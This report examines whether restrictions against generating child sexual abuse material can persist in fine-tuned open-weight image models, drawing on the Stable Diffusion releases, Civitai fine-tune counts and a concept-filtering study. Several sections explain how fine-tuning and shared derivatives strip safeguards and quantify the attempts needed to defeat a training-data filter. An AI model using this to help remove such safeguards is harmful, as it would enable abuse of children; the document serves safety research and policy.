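# Content restrictions that hold in every fine-tune of an open-weight model

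## Open weights, fine-tunes and the content at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2022, developers have released many open-weight image and video generators, and users have published thousands of retrained versions. Developers can build in content restrictions, which limit what a model will produce. Anyone who retrains the model may weaken or remove these restrictions, on purpose or by accident, so the copies people use can behave quite differently from the one the developer tested.

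Removing a restriction is a normal part of customising a model, and for most content few people object. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM, a term that covers both photographs and generated images) is the main exception. Child-protection groups want generators that cannot produce it, whoever uses them. Their demand raises a question of principle about which content warrants a limit in every copy. It also raises two practical questions: how far a set of weights can carry such a limit, and who could impose it.

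### Weights, diffusion and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers in those calculations that training sets. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The resulting file is typically several gigabytes for an image generator. Everything the model does, including any refusal it has learned, comes from the same billions of numbers, not from a list of rules that someone could read or lock. Further training changes those numbers.

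Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, the developer takes a picture $x_0$ with a caption $c$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, the factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1, where the picture is almost clean, to close to 0, where only static remains. The network estimates the noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the step number and the caption $c$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$.

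To make a new picture, the software reverses this process. It starts from pure noise and a text prompt. The network estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times, until a picture is left. Many newer models use a close variant that learns the direction from noise to picture. Video generators apply the same idea to a whole block of frames at once.

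The model does not look anything up when it generates an image. It has learned how words and visual features go together, and it can combine features that never appeared together in a training image, such as those of an astronaut and a horse. This ability is most of what makes these models useful, but it also means that removing one kind of image from the training data does not guarantee that the model cannot produce it.

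A fine-tune starts from a finished base model and continues the training on a smaller set of pictures, for instance one illustrator's drawings. That takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) makes it cheaper still. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights $W$, the user leaves it alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product gets added on top:

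$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, under one per cent of that. The adapter is therefore a small file. People who have the base model can swap adapters, combine them and adjust their strength. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the model-hosting site Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters there in 2024.

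A restriction that holds in every fine-tune would have to survive whatever $BA$ anyone chooses to add, including one added with no intent to weaken the restriction. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that research on language models has found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safety training. So an unrestricted fine-tune does not prove that anyone set out to make one.

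### Why a published model stays published

A downloaded model is an ordinary file that runs without an internet connection. Its owner can copy it, and the developer has no list of who holds it. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can reverse the release. Their framework concerns large general-purpose models, but the point holds for any downloadable file.

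A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls OpenAI had over DALL-E 2, an image generator released in April 2022. OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model over the internet. Kamachee and colleagues list the controls that this allowed: users had to register, software screened their prompts and the resulting pictures, and OpenAI could suspend accounts and keep updating the system as problems emerged. Researchers still got some sexual content out of it. All of these controls ran on OpenAI's own machines, and a developer that publishes weights has no equivalent. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works, and Tse and colleagues note that fixes take effect only where downstream developers adopt them.

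### Where a restriction can sit

There are six places to put one. They differ in who holds the controls once the weights are public.

| Place | What the restriction consists of | Who controls it after release | Does it reach a private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes material before the model learns from it | Whoever holds a copy and can train it | Yes, until someone teaches the model the missing material |
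| Later training | The developer trains the finished model to refuse or avoid certain outputs | Whoever holds a copy and can train it | Yes, until further training undoes it |
| External filter | Separate software checks prompts or pictures | Whoever runs the model | Only if that person keeps it switched on |
| Licence | Contract terms forbid certain uses | The developer, if it can find the user | On paper |
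| Hosting site | The site refuses or deletes models and fine-tunes | The site | No |
| Law | Statutes ban certain models, acts or images | Legislatures, police and courts | It binds the person who holds the copy |

Only the top two rows are model-level restrictions, meaning limits that are built into the weights and copied with them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, concluded that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse safeguards added by later training. It found that filtering harmful topics out of the training data appeared more robust, but it called the whole set of techniques immature. Tse and colleagues explain that filtering is more robust because no one can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Someone could still teach the model that capability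 but would need the material and the computing power, whereas undoing a learned refusal mostly means restoring access to a capability the model already has.

External filters are much weaker once the model is on someone else's computer. Stability AI released its Stable Diffusion generator in 2022 with a filter that users could switch off. Licences offer little more protection. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model, and when people modify a model and upload it again, the new version often lacks the original use restrictions.

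Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after a model is released. Legislators have started to restrict the models as well as the images. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model for producing CSAM, and a European Union ban on certain AI systems that generate it began to apply on 2 December 2026, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains.

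After release, the developer can still sue over the licence, ask a hosting site to delete a fine-tune, and decide what goes into its next model, but it has no technical control over the copies already in circulation. Any safeguard that has to be carried in the weights must therefore be built in before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, sorts technical safeguards by stage, from the choice of training data through training, evaluation and deployment to monitoring afterwards, and describes unsolved problems at each one.

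### The case for a restriction in every copy

Open weights have real benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model, people can run it on private data without sending that data to a company, and small groups can adapt it to needs that the developer would never have served. A restriction that nobody may remove cuts into all of this, so it needs a better justification than that some users will do bad things. The strongest argument for one rests on four conditions:

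- Making the content is itself the harm or the crime. With most dangerous material the damage comes later, when someone acts on it, and the law can step in between. Here there is no later stage to wait for.
- No ordinary use needs the content, so a restriction that works costs legitimate users nothing.
- The person depicted cannot opt out. The victim is not a customer, never accepted any terms, and may not know that the image exists.
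- One unrestricted copy can serve everyone, so a limit that holds in most copies may protect very few people.

The last condition is about how files spread, and it applies equally to every kind of content. It is the reason a restriction would have to hold in every fine-tune, but the other three conditions are needed to decide which content warrants one.

There is decent evidence that files spread this way. Tse and colleagues divide users into tiers by skill and observe that the least skilled need not modify anything, because a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Kamachee and colleagues trace a similar chain for sexual deepfakes, from a handful of developers, through hosting sites, to people who make specialised versions and to the apps built on top. They conclude that a few poorly safeguarded open-weight models, trained on web data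 that included pornography, did the most to enable the rise in such imagery after 2022.

The same condition can also count against the whole project. If one unrestricted copy is enough, and unrestricted image generators have been in circulation for four years, even a perfect restriction on the next model looks pointless. One reply, from Kamachee and colleagues, is that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get past them, because many people are not determined. Another is that a restriction matters most when a model can do something its predecessors could not. This follows from Tse and colleagues' recommendation to measure a release against what is already cheap and available. By that standard, the first open models to produce convincing video added far more than an image generator slightly better than last year's would.

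Another objection is that a lock that works on CSAM would also work on any other content a government or company wanted to suppress. This is one reason to be strict about what content qualifies.

### Which content qualifies

CSAM meets the conditions almost everywhere. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, regards every AI-made item as a violation of a child's rights in itself (IWF, 2026). British law treats a generated image that is indistinguishable from a photograph in the same way as a photograph, and it bans cartoon-like images separately, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. National laws differ, however, and according to the same page, AI-generated imagery of this kind is not illegal in every member state of the European Union.

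Much AI-generated CSAM involves real children. Offenders often train models on photographs of abuse victims, and IWF analysts regularly see new images of victims they already know. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) reports in *Generative AI (GAI)* that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, many of them targeted by someone in their own lives. A wholly invented child is a harder case because there is nobody to opt out. The other conditions still hold, however, and because the same weights produce both kinds of image, there is no dependable way to permit images of invented children while protecting real ones.

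A restriction on sexual images of children does not impair any ordinary use of a model if it covers only those images. But a developer who removes too broad a concept may also lose the model's ability to illustrate a paediatric textbook, which needs non-sexual pictures of children's bodies.

Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent, is a harder case. The victim's position is much the same. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that "nudifying" tools can now turn any publicly available image of a person into a sexual video, and almost anyone can get hold of a school yearbook photograph. But an adult may also want such a picture of herself, and a performer may sell them. An image made with consent could be identical to one made without it, and the weights contain no record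 of whether she agreed. A restriction in the model would therefore have to block something broader, such as all nudity or all likenesses of real people, including much that harms no one. Consent has to be checked outside the model, in an app, on a hosting site or in court.

Adult nudity in general does not qualify for a restriction that holds in every fine-tune. It has no victim when the adults shown are invented or consenting, and painters, medical illustrators and sex educators all have uses for it. There is still an indirect argument for restricting it. Kamachee and colleagues hold that developers foreseeably contribute to deepfake abuse if they train photorealistic video generators without effectively filtering out sexual content, add no adequate safeguards later and then publish the weights. They may well be right, but this is an argument for restricting nudity as a means of preventing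 abuse. Unlike an argument from the content itself, it requires weighing the abuse prevented against the lawful work lost.

Depicted violence more clearly fails to meet the conditions. War films, news graphics and history books depend on it, and a picture of a killing does not itself kill anyone. Satire is a useful test case because it fully meets one condition: a politician cannot opt out of being caricatured. But ridiculing the powerful is an ordinary use with a long history, and making the image is neither a crime in most democracies nor a harm of the relevant kind. Individual images in either category can still be unlawful, for instance as threats or defamation, but that depends on context that a model does not have.

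### The scale of the problem

Two organisations publish most of the figures in circulation, and they count different things.

The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have found or received and judged criminal under British law. In 2025 it recorded 4,586 realistic AI-generated images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year. AI videos rose far faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (January 2026), and 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe of Britain's legal categories. The percentage increase is meaningless from a base of 13, but the absolute increase is large, and it came as open video generators were becoming good enough to pass for real footage.

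The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (March 2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. If both years were counted the same way, the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. Still images would then have fallen by roughly a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply.

In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal, more than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, specifies that this figure covers only still images and compares it with 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the IWF's own annual count. The six-month total is about 40% higher than the 2025 total on Pandey's baseline and 38% higher on the IWF's. But 2025 was probably a low year for stills, so the growth since 2024 is less steep than the headline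 suggests.

Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves blocked online, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these may involve ordinary photo editing.

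NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the American reporting channel for child sexual exploitation. Reports to it involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these include forms of exploitation other than generated images, such as AI-written grooming guides, so the 2024 figure is not a count of images.

The 2025 total of 1.5 million is badly misleading. Amazon submitted about 1.1 million of those reports after scanning pictures and videos from the public web that it planned to use as training data. The reports concerned that data, not anything its models had produced. Amazon staff later reviewed the matches and found that 99.60% were false positives. The company confirmed 4,376 items as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

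Among the remaining reports, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 145,000 of users altering CSAM files with AI tools, more than 30,000 of users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt, and over 7,000 of users generating or possessing it. Another 133,000 did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's own labelling is a better guide to the amount of imagery. From January 2023 to December 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 submitted images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files had flagged just over 11,000.

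None of these totals separates open-weight models from hosted services, and none includes images that people make at home and never share. There is no comparable hotline count for intimate imagery of adults. The nearest substitute is web traffic, which measures interest better than output. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding by the analysis firm Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that the harms of AI-generated content used for crime and abuse are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

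## Stable Diffusion with and without nudity in its training data

Between August 2022 and July 2023, Stability AI released three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. It trained version 1 on web images that included pornography, then filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. After users protested, it released SDXL, whose training data it described only as "an internal dataset". Users fine-tuned all three and uploaded the results to the same hosting site, Civitai. The releases therefore provide an unplanned test of whether filtering the training data affects what people later do with a model. However, other things also changed between versions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

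### LAION-5B and version 1

Stability AI developed version 1 of Stable Diffusion with the company Runway and CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned web images that the non-profit LAION introduced in March 2022. Kamachee and colleagues describe the dataset as weakly curated, with a substantial amount of sexual material.

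The only technical barrier to nudity in Stable Diffusion version 1 was an external filter that users could switch off. The filter replaced any picture it flagged with a black image (Boykis, 2022). The weights had no such limit, so every fine-tune started with the ability to produce nudity.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, reports at least 1,679 instances. According to Gupta, reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had raised severe ethical concerns about harmful and copyrighted material in the dataset, but the ethics reviewers recommended accepting the paper because LAION would share the dataset elsewhere anyway. The paper later won an award. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, more than a year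 after SDXL came out, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version.

The confirmed abuse images were a tiny fraction of five billion and may not have been the main problem. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-protection organisation Thorn rated version 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data contained CSAM and because the model had learned from both explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children. Deleting every abuse image would have left the second risk in place, since a diffusion model can combine features it has learned separately. Thorn found that models based on version 1.5 and trained further on adult pornography were still the most popular means of making CSAM in offender communities on the dark web.

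### Version 2 and the backlash

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company again trained on part of LAION-5B, but this time removed adult content with a filter that LAION had built. Such a filter scores each picture for how likely it is to be explicit, and the developer discards everything above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more nudity but also more harmless pictures.

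Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the aim was to prevent child abuse, not to censor nudity. He wrote that an open model could not safely contain both children and explicit content, so developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning nudity and sexual content). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* also reports his reply to critics that anyone who wanted nudity could add it back by fine-tuning. He thought it much easier to add content to a model than to remove it, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users could top themselves. So the company never expected the restriction to hold in every fine-tune, only that people who wanted explicit images would do the extra work of adding them.

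Many users were furious, and Artnet News reported accusations of censorship. Creative Bloq quoted one person who thought the end user should have the choice and another who complained that the filter reacted to every other classical painting. A community that made explicit images planned to crowdfund its own unrestricted models.

The complaint about over-filtering was partly justified. When the company released version 2.1 on 7 December, it acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives, still excluded adult content, and trained version 2.0 further on the result. The restriction on nudity had made ordinary portraits harder to generate because the filter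 was crude, and a more accurate one would presumably have had less of this effect.

Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with LAION's OpenCLIP. A text encoder turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use. After the change, prompts that named celebrities or particular artists worked much less well. Users suspected that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work. Mostaque denied this and said that OpenAI's undisclosed training data had covered far more celebrities and artists than LAION's. Fortune (2022) attributed the loss of nudity to the training data, and the other losses to how the new version encoded that data.

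### The uncertain case of SDXL

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company gave in to the backlash and went back to training on sexual content. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. At the launch, Joe Penna of Stability AI told a reporter that the company had filtered "unsafe" imagery out of the training data (article reposted by Techsores, 2023). The technical paper *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), which Penna co-authored, describes the dataset's image sizes but not its content.

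Both accounts could be true if the company applied a much looser filter for SDXL than it had for version 2. SDXL is often treated as the return to unfiltered training, but without the data, outsiders cannot check how much the company filtered out.

### The count on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tunes of each generation on Civitai and the explicit images that people had posted there. Dividing each of their counts of explicit fine-tunes by the ratio they reported gives the row for other fine-tunes in the table below.

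| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual images in the training data | Included | Filtered out | Undisclosed |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP |
| Explicit fine-tunes | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit fine-tunes for each other fine-tune | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other fine-tunes (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
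| Hits in searches for explicit images | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |

For the fine-tunes, they relied on Civitai's labels for the base model and for explicit content. For video models, where they explain their method most fully, they searched the site with its adult-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the explicit total.

The image totals add the results of three searches per generation, each for a common word for nudity, so an image that matches two of the words is counted twice. Civitai also displays at most 100,000 results per search. One of the version 1 searches reached that limit, and all three SDXL searches probably did too, since they total 300,000. Both totals are therefore minimums, and the difference between them is not meaningful. The difference between either total and 128 is far too large for these problems to explain.

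Most of what Kamachee and colleagues counted is probably lawful. An explicit fine-tune may produce images of invented adults or cartoon characters. They use the numbers only as a proxy for abuse, partly because searching for the abuse itself would raise legal and ethical problems.

### How much of the fall the filter explains

From version 1 to version 2, explicit fine-tunes fell by a factor of about 199. That looks like a triumph for filtering until one looks at the other fine-tunes, which fell by a factor of about 81. People deserted version 2 for landscapes and cartoon animals as well. The overall fall splits into two parts:

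$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

The factor of 81 reflects the general loss of interest in version 2. The ratio of explicit to other fine-tunes also dropped from 0.49 to 0.20, which means explicit fine-tunes fell by a further factor of 2.45. If version 2 had kept version 1's ratio, its 930 other fine-tunes would have come with about 456 explicit ones. It had 186, roughly 40% of that.

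So a cautious reader might attribute a factor of 2.45 to the filter and the rest to version 2's unpopularity, but that estimate of the filter's effect could be too high or far too low. It could be too high because the new encoder handled celebrities poorly, which would matter more to someone making sexual deepfakes of them than to someone drawing castles. It could be far too low because the first filter removed so many images of people that version 2.0 drew people badly, which would put off many users with no interest in nudity. Users who want a single model for everything would also take their harmless projects elsewhere if that model couldn't produce nudity.

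Users also had little reason to put up with version 2's faults. When Podell and colleagues asked people to choose their favourite picture from four systems, SDXL with an extra refinement step won 48.44% of the votes and plain SDXL won 36.93%. Version 1.5 got 7.91% and version 2.1 got 6.71%, so the newer of these two was no improvement by this measure. Stability AI ran the test to show off SDXL, but it had no obvious motive to make version 2.1 look worse than 1.5.

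Users who switched to version 2 also had to give up a growing library of add-ons made for version 1. Version 1's text encoder represents each piece of a prompt with 768 numbers, and version 2's uses 1,024. The layers that read the prompt therefore have different shapes, and a LoRA adapter that changes those layers in one version does not fit the other. Incompatibility cannot fully explain why users stayed with version 1, though, because SDXL uses 2,048 numbers and broke compatibility too. Users adopted it anyway, presumably because its pictures were so much better.

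The explicit ratio rose to 0.69 with SDXL, which makes the filter a more plausible cause of the earlier dip, because a general decline in demand for explicit fine-tunes would not have reversed within a year. But SDXL also restored OpenAI's encoder, alongside a larger version of OpenCLIP, so the encoder and perhaps the filter changed back at the same time. If Penna's account is accurate and the filter was serious, SDXL counts against filtering, since users would have built 19,015 explicit fine-tunes on a filtered model. Kamachee and colleagues claim only a strong association, and allow that architecture and community preferences may have contributed.

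The counts are weakest as evidence of tamper resistance, because they reflect what people chose to make. While version 1 was free to download, hardly anyone had a reason to find out how much training version 2 needed to learn nudity. The 186 explicit fine-tunes suggest that some people did teach it, with results of unknown quality. To measure the difficulty, researchers would have to train the same architecture with and without the material, then try to teach the filtered copy what was left out. A team has since done this with pictures of children as the filtered material.

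### Competition from version 1

People who wanted explicit images could keep using version 1 instead of trying to defeat version 2's filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people "abandoned" version 2 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". A few Reddit posts may not represent users in general, but the fine-tune counts are consistent with them.

Stability AI lost users and got bad publicity because of the restriction. The restriction probably did little to protect potential victims, because the people most intent on making abusive images had the strongest reason to keep using the old model. A company that expects this outcome has a commercial reason to loosen its filter, and Stability AI did so within weeks.

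Filtering may still work. A restricted model can displace an unrestricted one if it is much better at the things most people want. SDXL shows that users will abandon their old add-ons for a big enough gain in quality, which version 2 did not offer. Timing matters too. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models shape what users expect and what developers build next. If Stability AI had filtered version 1, its users would have had no unrestricted version to go back to, and those who wanted nudity would have had to teach it to the model or wait for a competitor to release an unrestricted one.

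### Stability AI's current practice

Stability AI now says in *Stable Safety* that it removes unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". This excludes version 1, which it developed with others. The company's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also commits it to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training data, which makes Mostaque's 2022 argument company policy.

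According to its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI filters training images with classifiers. It has also compared a subset of its data with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and found no matches, though such lists cannot catch uncatalogued images. Before releasing a model, the company tries to provoke harmful output and, where it finds a problem, trains the model further to remove the concept. Testers use prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in for CSAM. The company tested all its generative models this way and found no CSAM-related problems. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not get it to produce any CSAM. These results are encouraging for the models as released, but testing a model with prompts reveals little about what it could do after fine-tuning.

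Stability AI has also tightened its terms. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, bans using its technology for content relating to sexual acts, including by people who run the weights on their own machines. Such terms are easier to enforce against a hosting site than against a private user. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would delete explicit images made with the affected models, fewer than 6,000 in total, and stop running 563 fine-tunes and other derivatives in its online generator, though these stayed available for download.

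The new policy affected models including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. Civitai said the policy did not apply to version 1.5, SDXL or fine-tunes of SDXL, and the site continued to allow explicit images from them. Kamachee and colleagues counted about 56,000 explicit fine-tunes of version 1 and SDXL combined. Stability AI's strictest terms therefore apply to models that few people used for explicit images.

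The older releases may also lead to legal costs. Huo (2026) reports in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* that new plaintiffs have joined a lawsuit against Stability AI and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. They allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. If courts hold developers liable for such images, releasing an unfiltered model could hurt a company more than losing users by filtering it.

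## Training image models without pictures of children

When Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, it removed sexual images and kept pictures of children. A developer could instead remove the pictures of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested how much protection this would give in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026). They trained image generators from scratch with and without pictures of children. Unlike the released versions of Stable Diffusion, which differed in several ways, these models differed only in their training data. Filtering made the target pictures somewhat harder to obtain, but further training undid most of that effect.

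### Why removing CSAM is not enough

Because diffusion models can combine things they learned separately, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Creţu and colleagues point out that the American legal definition has the same two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how models combine concepts. They used pictures of a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a small diffusion model on some of these combinations and tested it on the rest. With enough training, it could draw combinations it had never seen, even ones that differed from every training picture in two respects.

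Each result's score was the product of the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so one weak skill lowers the whole score. Suppose a hypothetical model gets shape and size each right 90% of the time but colour only 20%. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 16% of the time. Once colour also reaches 90%, this rises to 73%. The ability to draw a new combination can therefore appear quite suddenly. A filter that removes only one of two concepts is also fragile, because anyone who teaches the model the missing concept may get the combination as well.

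Okawa and colleagues found some encouragement for filtering. Their model learned to change an object's shape only after the number of relevant examples passed a threshold. They suggested that an imperfect filter might be enough if it left too few examples for the model to learn from. But the threshold varied, and about ten examples were enough for colour. They also warned against applying results from toy shapes directly to large models.

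Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got less comforting results with photographs of faces. They trained models on blond people without glasses and on people with other hair colours who wore glasses, so no training picture showed both features. With 750 pictures of glasses in the training set, about 0.1% of the generated faces combined the two. With 1,000, it was 1.5%. This apparent threshold describes only what the model tended to produce, and a model can look safe in ordinary use while still being able to combine the features. When the researchers steered a model towards the combination, this time with black hair, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for a rate of about 9%, and 250 for 27%.

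Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, advises developers of open models to try to keep depictions of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. It rates the likely impact of this separation as significant and predicts that it will hinder people who fine-tune a model as well as those who only prompt it. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies in the accompanying alliance. The alliance's shared principles are less specific than this advice. They include addressing the risk of having both kinds of material in the training data, but don't specify a method. In October 2025, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still called for more companies to take measures against models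 combining the two.

Creţu and colleagues found no earlier assessment of whether removing children would work.

### The stand-in

They filtered out children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit". Their definition covered paintings and partial views of a body as well as photographs, since a model might learn a child's proportions from a sculpture and skin texture from other images. A more drastic option was to remove all people. The developers of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, had tried this and could not get the resulting model to draw anyone, but such a model would be useless for much of what customers want.

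To test the filter, the researchers had to try to produce the combination it was meant to prevent. Generating CSAM is illegal where they work, even for research, and they also considered it unethical, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They chose glasses to represent sexual conduct because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child. They removed children from the training data but kept glasses, just as a developer relying on this filter alone would keep adult nudity.

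### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues describe an attack as a game. The attacker may first adapt the model, then enters a prompt, generates a picture and checks whether it shows what they wanted. Call the probability that one attempt succeeds $r$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-r)^n$. The number of attempts needed, $Q_\alpha$, is the smallest $n$ for which

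$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of at least one success that the attacker wants. The study sets it at 0.95.

Suppose a filter cuts $r$ from 0.5 to 0.2. Without the filter, four attempts give a 93.75% chance of success and five give 96.9%, so $n$ is 5. With the filter, thirteen attempts give 94.5% and fourteen give 95.6%, so $n$ is 14. The attacker has to generate nine more pictures, at a few seconds each. When $r$ is small, $n$ is roughly $3/r$. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts, which take a computer just over four hours at five seconds each.

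Attempts are only part of the cost. The full condition for a secure model is

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time it takes to generate and check one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is how long the developer wants to hold off an attacker. The researchers give 20 years as an example.

With a closed model, most attackers can only write prompts, so $t_1$ is zero and the developer has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. With open weights, an attacker can spend $t_1$ once to raise $r$ again, then generate as many pictures as they like. A filter that makes attackers need ten times as many attempts achieves little if some further training brings that number back down. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that adapting an open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Even then, the protection would last only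 until one person adapted the model and shared it.

### Finding the children

The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. Some estimated ages from faces, some used a yes-or-no answer from a model that can interpret images, and others used only the caption.

They checked the results against pictures that people had labelled by hand. On CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, the best image-only method found 87.9% of the pictures of children. Adding the captions raised this to 93.9%, but also raised the share of pictures without children that were wrongly flagged from 10.9% to 35.0%. On LAION-Face, a larger collection of web images containing faces, the best method found 92.4% of the pictures of children. Running it on the whole dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so they used the CC3M method instead, which found 87.3%.

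These detectors miss some pictures of children and also delete many pictures without any. Children appear in only about 7% of CC3M, but the filter deleted 27.2% of it, so roughly three in four of the deleted pictures showed no child. The filter missed about 9,800 pictures of children. Commercial developers train on billions of images, and at that scale the same miss rate would leave millions of them in the dataset. A company could pay people to check every picture, but Creţu and colleagues expect that only the richest companies could afford it.

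### What the filtered models could still do

The researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each dataset. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 1 and kept the settings, starting weights and data order as similar as possible. They then generated pictures and paid people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each one showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

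| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of children's pictures the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Children's pictures left in (estimated) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automated help in writing prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after further training, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
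| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age after further training | 11.3 | 9.9 |

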